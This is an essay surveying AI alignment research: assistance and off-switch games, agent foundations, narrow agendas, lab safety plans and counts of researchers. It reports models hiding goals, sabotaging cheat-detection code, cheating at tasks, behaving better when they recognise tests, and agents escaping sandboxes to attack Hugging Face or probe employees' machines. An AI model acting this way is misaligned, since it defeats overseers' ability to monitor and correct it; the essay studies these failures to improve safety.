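Russell's proposal keeps the agent but removes its fixed goal. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a machine should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from people's behaviour. He and his colleagues had expressed this idea mathematically in 2016 as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine receive the same reward $R(s, a_H, a_M; \theta)$. The reward depends on the situation $s$, both players' actions and the person's preferences $\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$, so the machine has to learn about it to do well.

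A machine in this position has a reason to let someone switch it off. Imagine that it is about to book an expensive holiday for its owner. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner would like the trip, which is worth 40 points, and a 30% chance that the owner would hate it, which costs 60. It has three options:

- Book the trip at once, for an expected $0.7 \times 40 - 0.3 \times 60 = 10$ points.
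- Switch itself off, for 0 points.
- Propose the trip and let the owner switch it off, for $0.7 \times 40 = 28$ points, if the owner always chooses correctly.

It does best by proposing the trip, since the owner will stop it in exactly the cases where it would have done harm. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed this as the off-switch game in 2017. If $U$ is the value of the action to the person, deferring to someone who always chooses correctly can never be worse, because

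$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

People make mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability $e$, proposing the trip is worth $28 - 46e$ points, which is better than booking it as long as $e$ is below 39%. But a machine that learns enough about an owner who makes mistakes will stop deferring to them. For example, if it has watched its owner for years and is 99% sure that the owner would like the trip, proposing it is better than booking it only if $e$ is below 1.5%.

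Yudkowsky and others think this means the idea cannot provide corrigibility. Defenders of Russell's approach can answer that a machine that knows what its owner wants does no harm by acting on it. That answer holds only if the machine's confidence is justified. If its assumptions about how preferences show up in behaviour are wrong, it can become very sure of the wrong preferences, and it will then treat its owner's attempts to stop it as mistakes. Russell therefore wants machines that never rule out any preference a person might have, though such machines are hard to build.

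The basic game also assumes that $\theta$ stays the same. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), whose work Shen and colleagues discuss, let preferences change over time and let the machine influence them. It is then unclear whether the machine should serve the preferences its owner has now, those they will have later, or those they would have had without the machine. If it serves the later preferences, it can do well by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

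Most of the assistance games that researchers have solved are small. The most ambitious attempt is *AssistanceZero* (2025), in which Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and others trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft. The assistant had to work out which of more than $10^{400}$ possible structures a player wanted to build, and it reduced the number of actions human players needed. This is an advance on earlier examples, but the range of possible goals was known beforehand. Nobody knows how to write down the range of things a person might want from a general-purpose AI system, or how to make a large language model represent its uncertainty about them.

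### Mathematical theories of agency

MIRI's researchers thought that aligning a powerful agent first required understanding what an agent is, especially one that is part of the world it reasons about and can modify itself. Their agent foundations research aimed at a theory that people could later use to design an agent with stable, chosen goals.

Its best-known result, *Logical Induction* (2016), concerns reasoning about mathematics with limited time. Nobody has worked out the $10^{100}$th digit of $\pi$, so a sensible reasoner should think there is about a 10% chance that it is a 7. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that treats such probabilities as market prices. If it kept pricing claims like this one at 50%, a simple trader could bet against them and make unlimited profit at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no trader that runs in a reasonable time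 can exploit the algorithm this way, though the algorithm is far too slow to use.

Agent foundations never produced a design for an aligned agent. In 2024 MIRI decided that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time and put most of its effort into policy and public communication.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has a more definite end product in mind. Her learning-theoretic agenda tries to prove that an AI system with a given design will do nearly as well, by its user's standards, as if it had known the truth from the start. The shortfall is called regret. Mistakes that can't be undone make this difficult. If an agent faces two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 every day and the other to its destruction, and can't tell which is which, it loses half of the possible reward on average, however clever it is. Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can avoid such traps if it may sometimes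 let an advisor act in its place. If the advisor never walks into a trap and sometimes makes the best choice, the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero over a long enough period. Unlike the overseer in amplification, the advisor does not have to evaluate the agent's work.

The real world is also more complicated than any hypothesis an agent can hold. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. Suppose a bet pays 10 if it rains and loses 8 if it doesn't, and the agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%. At 50% the bet is worth 1 on average, but at 40% it loses 0.8, so the agent declines. The set $W$ in guaranteed safe AI has the same purpose.

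Kosoy has also sketched a complete system that would infer from its observations which agents existed before it was built, identify its user among them, work out the user's goals and pursue them. The approach depends on a mathematical definition of an agent's goals that captures what people want. If the definition is slightly wrong, the proof guarantees that the system will efficiently pursue the wrong goals.

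Critics doubt that this theory will ever apply to neural networks, which developers train without specifying how they reason. The Alignment Research Center's theory at least starts from such networks. Kosoy's supporters can reply that a theory would tell developers what kind of system to aim for, and that AI systems have become very good at mathematics. These systems can now prove theorems far faster than people could a year ago. But most of the difficulty in Kosoy's agenda is in finding the right definitions, and people find that kind of conceptual research the hardest to judge.

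Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research after winning a Fields Medal this year and founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers, a fellow mathematician who joined the institute's advisory panel, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that Tsimerman thinks a treaty to slow AI down would achieve far more than better theory could, especially in the short term. Tsimerman argues that reducing the risk of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average.

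### The four routes compared

Hubinger's four criteria show where each proposal stops. The table describes guaranteed safe AI in its original form, before the UK programme changed.

| | Guaranteed safe AI | Scientist AI | Assistance games | Kosoy's agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | A written safety specification | Accurate prediction, with no goal | The person's own preferences | Goals inferred from the user |
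| Inner alignment | Containment, and proofs about outputs | Training that ignores the effects of predictions | Silent | Proofs about the whole design |
| Training competitiveness | No overall cost estimate | Silent on cost | Silent on cost | Silent on cost |
| Performance competitiveness | Perhaps 5–12% of GDP for the strictest version | Science and guardrails, not independent action | Any task, in principle | Any task, in principle |
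| Path from current models | Use them to write designs and proofs | Train on relabelled data | Silent beyond games | Silent |

None of the four includes an estimate of what it would cost to build a system that could compete with the best current ones. This matters less to Russell, who said in December that safe AI is possible but companies won't build it without regulation, according to Transformer. If governments banned everything less safe, developers could afford an expensive method. Dalrymple's original plan relied on the same kind of political support. Losing it was one reason the UK programme changed course, though ARIA mainly attributes the change to faster AI progress than it had expected.

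Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI are the easiest to start on with today's technology, and each could support the other. A predictor that explains its reasoning could propose world models for people to audit, and proofs could then limit what an agent does with its predictions. Assistance games and Kosoy's agenda aim for a more useful result, an agent that can help with anything, but neither yet includes a training procedure that a developer with a large language model could try.

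## Can narrow agendas add up to a solution?

AI companies already train and release models without a complete plan for alignment. They safeguard these models with whatever alignment research has produced so far, such as ways to inspect a model's internals, harden it against attack, test it, or study how it might go wrong. Each of these comes from a narrow agenda. If enough of them work, and each catches problems the others miss, developers might not need a complete plan.

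### Four agendas and what they have produced

Interpretability researchers study a network's activations and parameters to work out what it is computing. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this helps people find a hidden goal. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and also trained it not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. The training data contained documents related to the goal, which made the search easier. If a team searched an ordinary model and found no hidden goal, it couldn't tell whether the model had none or the search had missed it.

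Simpler tools of this kind are already in daily use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers on its models' activations at every step as they generate text, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors, an increase that would fail Christiano's strict test of competitiveness if it were permanent.

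Robustness research aims to make models behave well even on inputs designed to make them misbehave. In 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers on examples generated from written rules to screen a model's inputs and outputs. On 10,000 artificial attacks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. But when Anthropic invited the public to attack the system, four people got past every level of the challenge within a week. The method also protects against malicious users, which is a different problem from a model that has bad intentions itself.

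Evaluations measure what a model does in chosen situations. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained the model o3 to reason about written rules against covert action. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that models behave better when they recognise a test. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

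Evaluations can also miss situations that nobody thought to include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. During limited use inside the company, it failed in ways that none of the existing evaluations had captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and, without a good reason, started exploring other machines, including some of other employees' machines. This did no harm, but such behaviour would be serious in a more capable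 model.

In the fourth agenda, researchers deliberately create misaligned models, which they call model organisms after the fruit flies and other easily studied species that biologists use. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model texts about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it in real training environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but left problems when it acted as an agent. A simpler remedy, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, worked better. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

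These agendas help one another. Marks and colleagues needed a deliberately misaligned model, or "model organism", to test their interpretability tools, and MacDiarmid and colleagues needed evaluations to discover that the misbehaviour had spread. A model organism may still differ from a model that becomes misaligned by accident, because its makers choose the fault and know roughly where to look.

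### Parts before plans, or plans before parts

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has defended narrow work. Like its critics, he didn't think the techniques proposed so far could align arbitrarily capable systems at a competitive cost, even if researchers combined them all and solved every practical difficulty. But he thought they were worth developing because they might be enough for slightly superhuman systems that could take over the research, or might become parts of a better plan. He wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback obviously doesn't solve the whole problem, but is a step towards amplification, in which a model helps the human judges.

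OpenAI's work on book summaries supports this, since its researchers used human feedback to train a model on a task they had divided into parts. Useful techniques also remain useful when the overall plan changes. A probe that detects deception would help an amplified overseer, a judge in a debate, or a company whose only plan is to watch its models closely.

Shlegeris also gave the main argument against his view. Someone may eventually find a well-founded method that solves all the smaller problems at once, just as modern deep learning replaced a lot of earlier research on computer vision. Work on those problems would then have been wasted. One reader worried instead that researchers were looking for reasons to continue with methods they already knew would not be enough.

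Alignment may also never have a grand theory, or need one. John Maxwell commented that he couldn't think of any grand theories that had been useful in computer security. Even widely used cryptographic systems depend on factoring large numbers being hard, which nobody has proved. Maxwell's point about theory is fair, but cryptographers know which assumption their systems depend on and can tell users what to replace if it fails. A company that adds safety tools one at a time may not know what its safety depends on.

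Complete plans can reveal problems that narrow agendas might miss, even when the plans don't work. Christiano found the problem of informed oversight by asking what an overseer in iterated amplification would need to know. Writing a safety case for debate likewise showed that a model needs to explore enough behaviour during training, which the rules of debate don't guarantee. Researchers who only improved the judge might not have noticed this problem.

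### Will ordinary AI development supply the parts?

Some researchers doubt that alignment needs a separate agenda. In 2019 Pushmeet Kohli, who worked on robustness at DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that problems of alignment and reliability appear everywhere in machine learning. According to Rob Wiblin's summary, Kohli thought this blurred the line between safety research and other research. People who make systems more capable also help with safety, because a system is useful only if it does what its users want, and people who improve reliability make systems more capable. Kohli was optimistic that developers would fix the problems gradually.

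Christiano discussed these views with Wiblin in an exchange that Bensinger (2019) posted as *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*. He agreed that the two kinds of work are closely linked, and thought it more likely than not that people would find a good solution. But he distinguished work that changes when things become possible from work that changes how they turn out. If all AI research went 20% faster, developers would get better safety methods sooner, but they would also get dangerous systems sooner, so the average AI project has about zero effect on the balance between safety and danger. Christiano wanted people who care about the long term to choose problems that companies would not already have to solve to make their products useful.

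He gave an example of each kind of problem. A system that misunderstands its instructions is a bad product, so companies will work hard to teach systems what people mean. A system that understands what people want but isn't trying to provide it could be much more dangerous, and it might sell well for a long time before anyone noticed the problem.

Christiano still liked several of the narrow methods Kohli's group was developing. Ordinary training can't rule out a catastrophic failure in a new situation, because it only corrects failures that occur during training. Adversarial training uses an opponent to search for situations where the system would fail, but the opponent won't find them all. Formal verification tries to cover the cases the opponent misses. Christiano was glad that people were learning the limits of both methods, although he thought there was a chance of "tens of percent"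 that humanity would mishandle AI and lose most of the value of the future.

Events since then give some support to both Kohli and Christiano. Companies have strong commercial reasons to stop agents from cheating at tasks, as Kohli's view predicts. But some agents cheat even though they understand the rules, which is the kind of failure that worried Christiano, and companies released models with this problem before solving it.

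### The hard bits

In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed about a dozen research plans and argued that most of them avoid the problem he expects to be fatal, which he calls the sharp left turn. He thinks that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to carry over to a huge range of new situations, but its good behaviour will not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but the minds it produced could do far more than survive in the ancestral environment, and they went on to invent contraception. Most of what people can do today comes from culture, which developed much faster than genes could change. An AI system might similarly improve through its own thinking, so that developers could no longer correct each change with gradient descent.

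Soares supports interpretability research but listed three things that would have to happen for it to solve this problem. The tools would have to keep working after the turn. The system's design would have to let people redirect it towards a concept of their choosing. And the tools would have to give people enough understanding to do so. He was sceptical of all three and expected interpretability to strengthen some other plan.

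Soares also criticized eliciting latent knowledge. He argued that the reporter might fail to keep up if the system suddenly developed new concepts, and that a reporter that did keep up would have to become very capable itself, so people would then have to make sure it stayed honest. He was more favorable to some narrow agendas, including Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, which he thought would solve a large part of the problem if it succeeded, though he didn't expect it to. He judged projects by whether they worked on the step most likely to fail, which a plan can fail to do even if it covers every step.

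He also said he would start to feel hopeful if 200 people were pursuing 100 fairly independent agendas of this kind. The arithmetic supports him. If each had a 1% chance of solving the problem and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Christiano replied that the sharp left turn was too vague to guide research. He recommends finding the hardest difficulties that researchers can describe concretely and working on those, while accepting that other difficulties will appear later. He also warned against giving up on a direction before seeing where it gets stuck. ARC already asked how systems might gain abilities other than by gradient descent:

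- A model might search internally for plans or hypotheses.
- Patterns of thought inside a model might compete, with the ones that gain influence coming to dominate.
- A model might work out how to think better.
- It might design new algorithms that have alignment problems of their own.

Christiano thought some of these problems were real but none was clearly fatal to ARC's approach. He argued that a model that is still aligned when it designs a new algorithm would also try to make that algorithm safe. He asked Soares to describe what such a system would be computing and why a particular method would fail on it.

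Wentworth objected that describing the problem concretely may be the hardest part. If so, researchers who only work on difficulties they can already describe will keep missing the problem. Christiano answered that a concrete description doesn't have to be formal. It only needs examples of the difficulty and an account of how it defeats particular methods. He added that existing methods fail for reasons more basic than the sharp left turn, and that he knew of none for which it was the only flaw.

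Christiano's standard is more useful for choosing what to do next, because researchers can tell when they have made progress. But Soares is right that progress on one difficulty is no evidence about a harder one. AI abilities have improved fairly smoothly since 2022, which counts only weakly against his view, because he hadn't predicted an early jump and had written that he didn't expect much more warning than people already had. Expecting so little further warning also makes his view hard to test, which was Christiano's complaint.

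### Steps multiply, and so do blind spots

Two sums show what it takes for separate results to add up. For the first, suppose that a safe outcome needs five things: a good training objective, a model that pursues it, a way to notice failures, a way to contain them, and a company that will stop when it should. If each has a 70% chance of working and they are independent, the chance that all five work is

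$$0.7^5 \approx 17\%.$$

For a 90% chance overall, each step would need a chance of about 98%.

Narrow research can help a great deal by supplying alternatives. With two independent methods for each step, each with a 70% chance of working, a step fails only 9% of the time, and the chance that all five steps work rises to $0.91^5$, or 62%. But somebody has to know what the five steps are. If one of them has only a 10% chance because nobody is working on it, the overall chance is about 7%, even with two methods for each of the other four.

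The second sum concerns checks that do the same job. Suppose an interpretability tool, an evaluation and a monitor each miss 10% of dangerous failures. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a failure only 0.1% of the time:

$$0.1^3 = 0.001.$$

Now suppose that one failure in twenty defeats all three, perhaps because the model has recognised that it is being tested. Each check can still miss 10% overall if it misses about 5.3% of the remaining failures. The chance that a failure gets past all three is then

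$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 5\%,$$

which is about 50 times higher. Each check looks exactly as good as before to the team that built it. A fourth check with the same weakness would leave the figure at 5%.

Dependence between steps can also raise the overall chance of success. If all five steps in the first calculation succeed or fail for the same reason, such as whether models turn out to be basically honest, that chance could be as high as 70%. Finding out whether narrow results add up therefore requires studying how they are related, and no single narrow agenda includes that task.

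### How two laboratories combine the parts

Google DeepMind has published one of the most detailed attempts. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) divide the dangers of advanced AI into misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes by AI systems, and structural risks that arise when many people and systems interact. They concentrate on the first two, and propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model, by using AI to improve oversight and by identifying which situations training has to cover. The second assumes that the first has failed, so it treats the model as an untrusted insider and limits harm through monitoring and restricted access.

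Shah and colleagues prefer methods that developers could quickly add to current training, because they think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and methods with stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time. They also assume that general abilities won't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort increase gradually, though progress could still be very fast in calendar time. Developers would then have a chance to test each method on slightly more capable systems and discover which assumptions were wrong. Anyone who expects a sharp left turn will reject the assumption that abilities won't jump, and therefore much of the plan.

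DeepMind's plan covers systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves changes in a system's goals over time and the new risks of superintelligence to later work, so it is incomplete by the standard of the whole-problem approaches. Shah and colleagues note that developers could adapt the plan to build AI systems that do safety research. Those systems would then have to solve the problems the plan leaves open.

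The plan does consider how its parts interact. To avoid shared blind spots, Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the people who attack a system's protections separate from those who design them. They also warn against using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, since the model might learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it. A team that only wanted to reduce bad behaviour could easily train on the verdicts of another team's monitor and ruin it.

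OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a different kind of combined plan. It would require developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Safety cases normally concern deployment, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), but OpenAI wants to use them during training because its agents had already caused harm before release. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings its own complications.

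The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the proposed safeguards under three headings. The last column of the table adds a way each could fail.

| Safeguard | Examples | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit tests | Graders reward a cheat they don't recognise |
| Containment | Use partly trained models to attack the sandbox, then repair the flaws | The model finds a flaw that the testers missed |
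| Monitoring | Alert a person on call, pause the run automatically, keep records that nobody can alter | The model's reasoning doesn't reveal what it is doing |

All three failures become more likely as models become more capable. A model that is better at hacking is more likely to escape from a sandbox, and one that understands its situation better is more likely to find cheats that graders miss and to notice when it is being watched. The layers therefore share at least one cause of failure. OpenAI seems to recognise part of this, since it recommends tracking how often models realise that they are being tested and stopping a run when that rate passes a set limit.

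The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach to the use of models inside and outside the company, with a safety review before each stage. The company relies most on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure that a model is aligned, and relies more on alignment once the model has access to real systems. These procedures are a careful way to decide whether to proceed with a particular model, but they don't explain how to align a model much more capable than its overseers, and OpenAI doesn't claim that they do.

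### Learning from failure

The case that such parts will be enough depends heavily on developers being able to release a model, see what goes wrong and fix it before the next one. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because new models are too expensive, improve too slowly during training and have so far been only modestly better than their predecessors for any single one to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Jan Leike likewise argues that Anthropic can develop its safeguards step by step along with its models. Ryan Greenblatt, who is more worried than either, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected.

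The attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 is the most serious test of this argument so far. OpenAI's agents carried it out after breaking out of their evaluation sandbox. METR's brief independent investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August 2026 technical report.

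Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI then stopped certain frontier workloads that could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI also introduced stricter isolation, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Later it replayed records of the attack through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

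A replay is an easy test, because the engineers already knew what had happened when they built the system. The next incident, on 20 September, was a fairer test. A model in training used a mistake in the network's settings to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on a Chinese technology site. The company has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

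Supporters of iteration can point to a great improvement between July and September. The July attack also caused no lasting disaster, as Garriga-Alonso would expect. But containment failed again about ten weeks after the first escape, even though OpenAI had rebuilt much of it. In July, an outside victim reported the problem before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Developers can learn from a failure only if they notice it and can still correct it, and neither incident shows that they could do this with a system far better than people at hiding its actions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects problems to become especially likely when systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they can then do many more things, including concealing their actions.

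Failures may already be getting harder to notice. Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on models writing out their reasoning, and the company calls a model more monitorable if, for example, it states that it intends to cheat. OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Monitors can still examine the model's actions and activations. But if the written reasoning leaves out the important part, reviewer models that read the reasoning and investigators that read the full transcript both have less evidence, so they are likely to miss the same failures.

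Developers can damage monitorability by accident. OpenAI discovered that automated graders could see the models' reasoning during some of the training for several earlier models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. This could teach a model to write reasoning that earns higher scores. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are hard to measure, and an outside reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI already had a policy against grading reasoning but failed to implement it correctly, so a better plan on paper would not have prevented the mistake.

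Companies could measure how often their safeguards fail together. Suppose a company plants 200 dangerous failures in realistic training runs and applies three checks that each miss 10% of them. If the checks are independent, probably none of the failures will get past all three. If one failure in twenty can evade every check, about ten will get through. That result would be a reason to look for a different kind of check before improving the existing ones. A good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one, because the company can plant only failures that somebody has thought of.

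## How many researchers have worked on complete routes?

Most alignment researchers work on parts of the problem. Few work on complete routes under any definition, but the number could be below ten or above 100 depending on what qualifies as a complete route. Nobody keeps a register, so the figures are estimates by a few people who went through the field's websites and papers. They usually count in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on alignment count as one.

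### The counts

In 2022 Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland surveyed what each group in technical alignment was doing, and reported that ARC, Christiano's organisation, had three researchers. Stephen McAleese estimated that year that the whole technical field had about 300 full-time equivalents, so ARC made up about 1% of it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, used similar figures in 2023 to argue that almost nobody was working on the central problem. He thought there were plausibly 100,000 machine learning researchers, or roughly 300 for every alignment researcher. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its scalable alignment team.

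The research itself worried him more than the number of researchers. He thought ARC was relying on elaborate mathematics in a field that had mostly advanced through experiments and crude tricks. He doubted that interpretability would be ready in time, and thought MIRI's theory was too far removed from real networks. He thought the companies had the closest thing to a workable plan, which was to strengthen human feedback with AI help and then have early AI systems assist with the research, but he wanted that as a fallback. This was one person's impression, and one part is now out of date, because OpenAI set up a much larger team for that plan a few months later.

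The most detailed figures come from an annual review that estimates the number of staff on each agenda. Its first edition, in late 2023, gave a guess of 30 people for Superalignment. It also had a category for end-to-end solutions, whose five entries total 22 people. Half of them worked at Conjecture, a London company that wanted to build AI systems that reason in human-like steps. The later editions are *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and most of their ranges are very wide.

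| Date | Who counted | What they counted | How | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Larsen and Lifland | ARC | Survey of research groups | 3 |
| 2022 | McAleese | Whole technical field | Staff of known organisations | 300 |
| 2023 | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI's scalable alignment team | His own estimate | About 7 |
| Late 2023 | First annual review | Superalignment | Guess, marked as uncertain | 30 |
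| Late 2023 | First annual review | Five end-to-end plans | Sum of its entries (arithmetic) | 22 |
| 2024 | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* | Guaranteed safe AI | Range for the agenda | 10–50 |
| September 2025 | McAleese | Whole technical field | Staff of 68 organisations | 620 |
| Late 2025 | Arb Research | Guaranteed safe AI | Range for the agenda | 10–100 |
| Late 2025 | Arb Research | Scientist AI | Range for the agenda | 1–10 |
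| Late 2025 | Arb Research | Heuristic arguments, mainly at ARC | Range for the agenda | 1–10 |
| Late 2025 | Arb Research | Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | Single estimate | 3 |

None of these counts covers Ought during its factored cognition experiments. By late 2023 most of its staff had moved to a new company, Elicit, and the first review gave a question mark instead of a number. The programmers in Ought's relay experiment were participants, so counting them wouldn't show how many researchers Ought employed.

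McAleese's 620 is the best available figure for the whole field, but it is rough. He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. His list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. Other errors make the total too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that it had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, not the 10 McAleese had listed. The same researcher pointed out that the list omits many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that. McAleese's figure of 40 for Anthropic also seems low, since Arb Research found 13 safety teams there, though not all of them do technical research.

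The total also depends on whether alignment research includes ordinary post-training, the work of adjusting a trained model to behave as its developer wants. Arb estimates that more than 500 people do this work, compared with more than 1,000 in its 2024 edition. The gap probably comes from different guesses, since nothing suggests that half of these people left. Including them would roughly double the field and halve each complete route's share of it.

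There seems to be no newer count of the whole field. In McAleese's model, the field grows by 21% a year, and extrapolating at that rate would give about 750 people by September 2026.

### How the definition decides the answer

The ranges below are sums of Arb's estimates, and the shares use McAleese's 620 as the total.

| Definition | FTEs in 2025 | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification itself | 0–10 | 0–1.6% |
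| Scalable oversight | 8–40 | 1.3–6.5% |
| Any complete route, including scalable oversight | 23–163 | 3.7–26% |

Iterated amplification no longer has its own entry in Arb's review. The lower figure of zero counts only people working on the original loop under that name. The upper figure adds everyone working on heuristic arguments, which ARC developed to solve a problem amplification had left open. Someone may still be working on the loop inside a company. Google DeepMind, for example, has an "amplified oversight" team, but Arb doesn't give its size.

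The range for scalable oversight is the sum of the ranges for three agendas: training strong models on weak supervision (2–20 people), having AI systems supervise the improvement of other systems (1–10), and proving that a safety method would work given enough resources (5–10). The sum leaves out some people because Arb gives no number for debate, and it counts others twice because the three agendas share researchers. They also share researchers with debate. Benjamin Hilton of the UK AI Security Institute, for instance, appears under both debate and the proofs.

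The third range adds guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI, heuristic arguments and Kosoy's agenda. Most of its width comes from the estimate of 10 to 100 people for guaranteed safe AI. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, a large part of that agenda, has since stopped aiming at a complete route. Without guaranteed safe AI, the range is 13 to 63 people, or 2–10% of the field. The third range also involves double counting, because Arb lists Bengio's organisation LawZero under guaranteed safe AI although its main project is Scientist AI. The sum excludes assistance games because the only available figure is the 2024 edition's "10+".

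McAleese's list provides a check, because he assigned staff to organisations instead of agendas. He lists 10 people at LawZero, four at ARC, two in Kosoy's group and one at the British funder ARIA, for a total of 17, or just under 3% of the field. Adding CHAI and Conjecture, with 10 each, brings the total to 37, or 6%. So a few dozen people seems more likely than either end of the third range, at least outside the large companies.

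The number of people working on automated alignment research inside those companies could change the answer more than anything else, but nobody has published a count. In 2025 Arb found a team for it at Google DeepMind, but no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI. Anthropic has since published several experiments on it. Arb estimates that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of the five largest Western developers, so even if every safety researcher at these companies worked on automating alignment research, they would be a small part of the workforce.

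The figures can't show whether the share of researchers working on complete routes has fallen. If the field grew by 28% after 2022, as in McAleese's earlier model, it had about 384 people in 2023. The 22 working on end-to-end plans would have been 6% of the field, or 14% with Superalignment included. Both percentages fall inside the range for 2025. The change is clearer for ARC, which grew from three researchers to four between 2022 and 2025 while the field doubled.

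### Wentworth's selection argument

John Wentworth, who also criticised factored cognition, thinks the field drives people away from its hardest problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) he imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). She learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob has produced something, but it is very hard to measure whether his work makes human survival more likely.

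Two problems that attract the same number of researchers can have very different numbers still working on them a few years later if people leave one faster. Suppose 100 people start on debate and 100 on ELK, and each year 80% of those on debate stay but only 40% of those on ELK. After three years, 51 people are still working on debate and six on ELK.

Wentworth thinks companies choose between theories in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI will prefer a safety thinker whose views can be stretched to permit racing over one who says that racing and alignment are incompatible. Individual researchers also turn away from the hard part of a problem. A newcomer to ELK may briefly ask how to solve it without relying on the sensors at all, see no way to begin, and turn to an easier version. She can always justify this afterwards, for example by saying that the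 easier version will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the rest.

Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. Many people enter the field through student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He says these clubs attract fairly typical science students, but progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. He has tried training people himself and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

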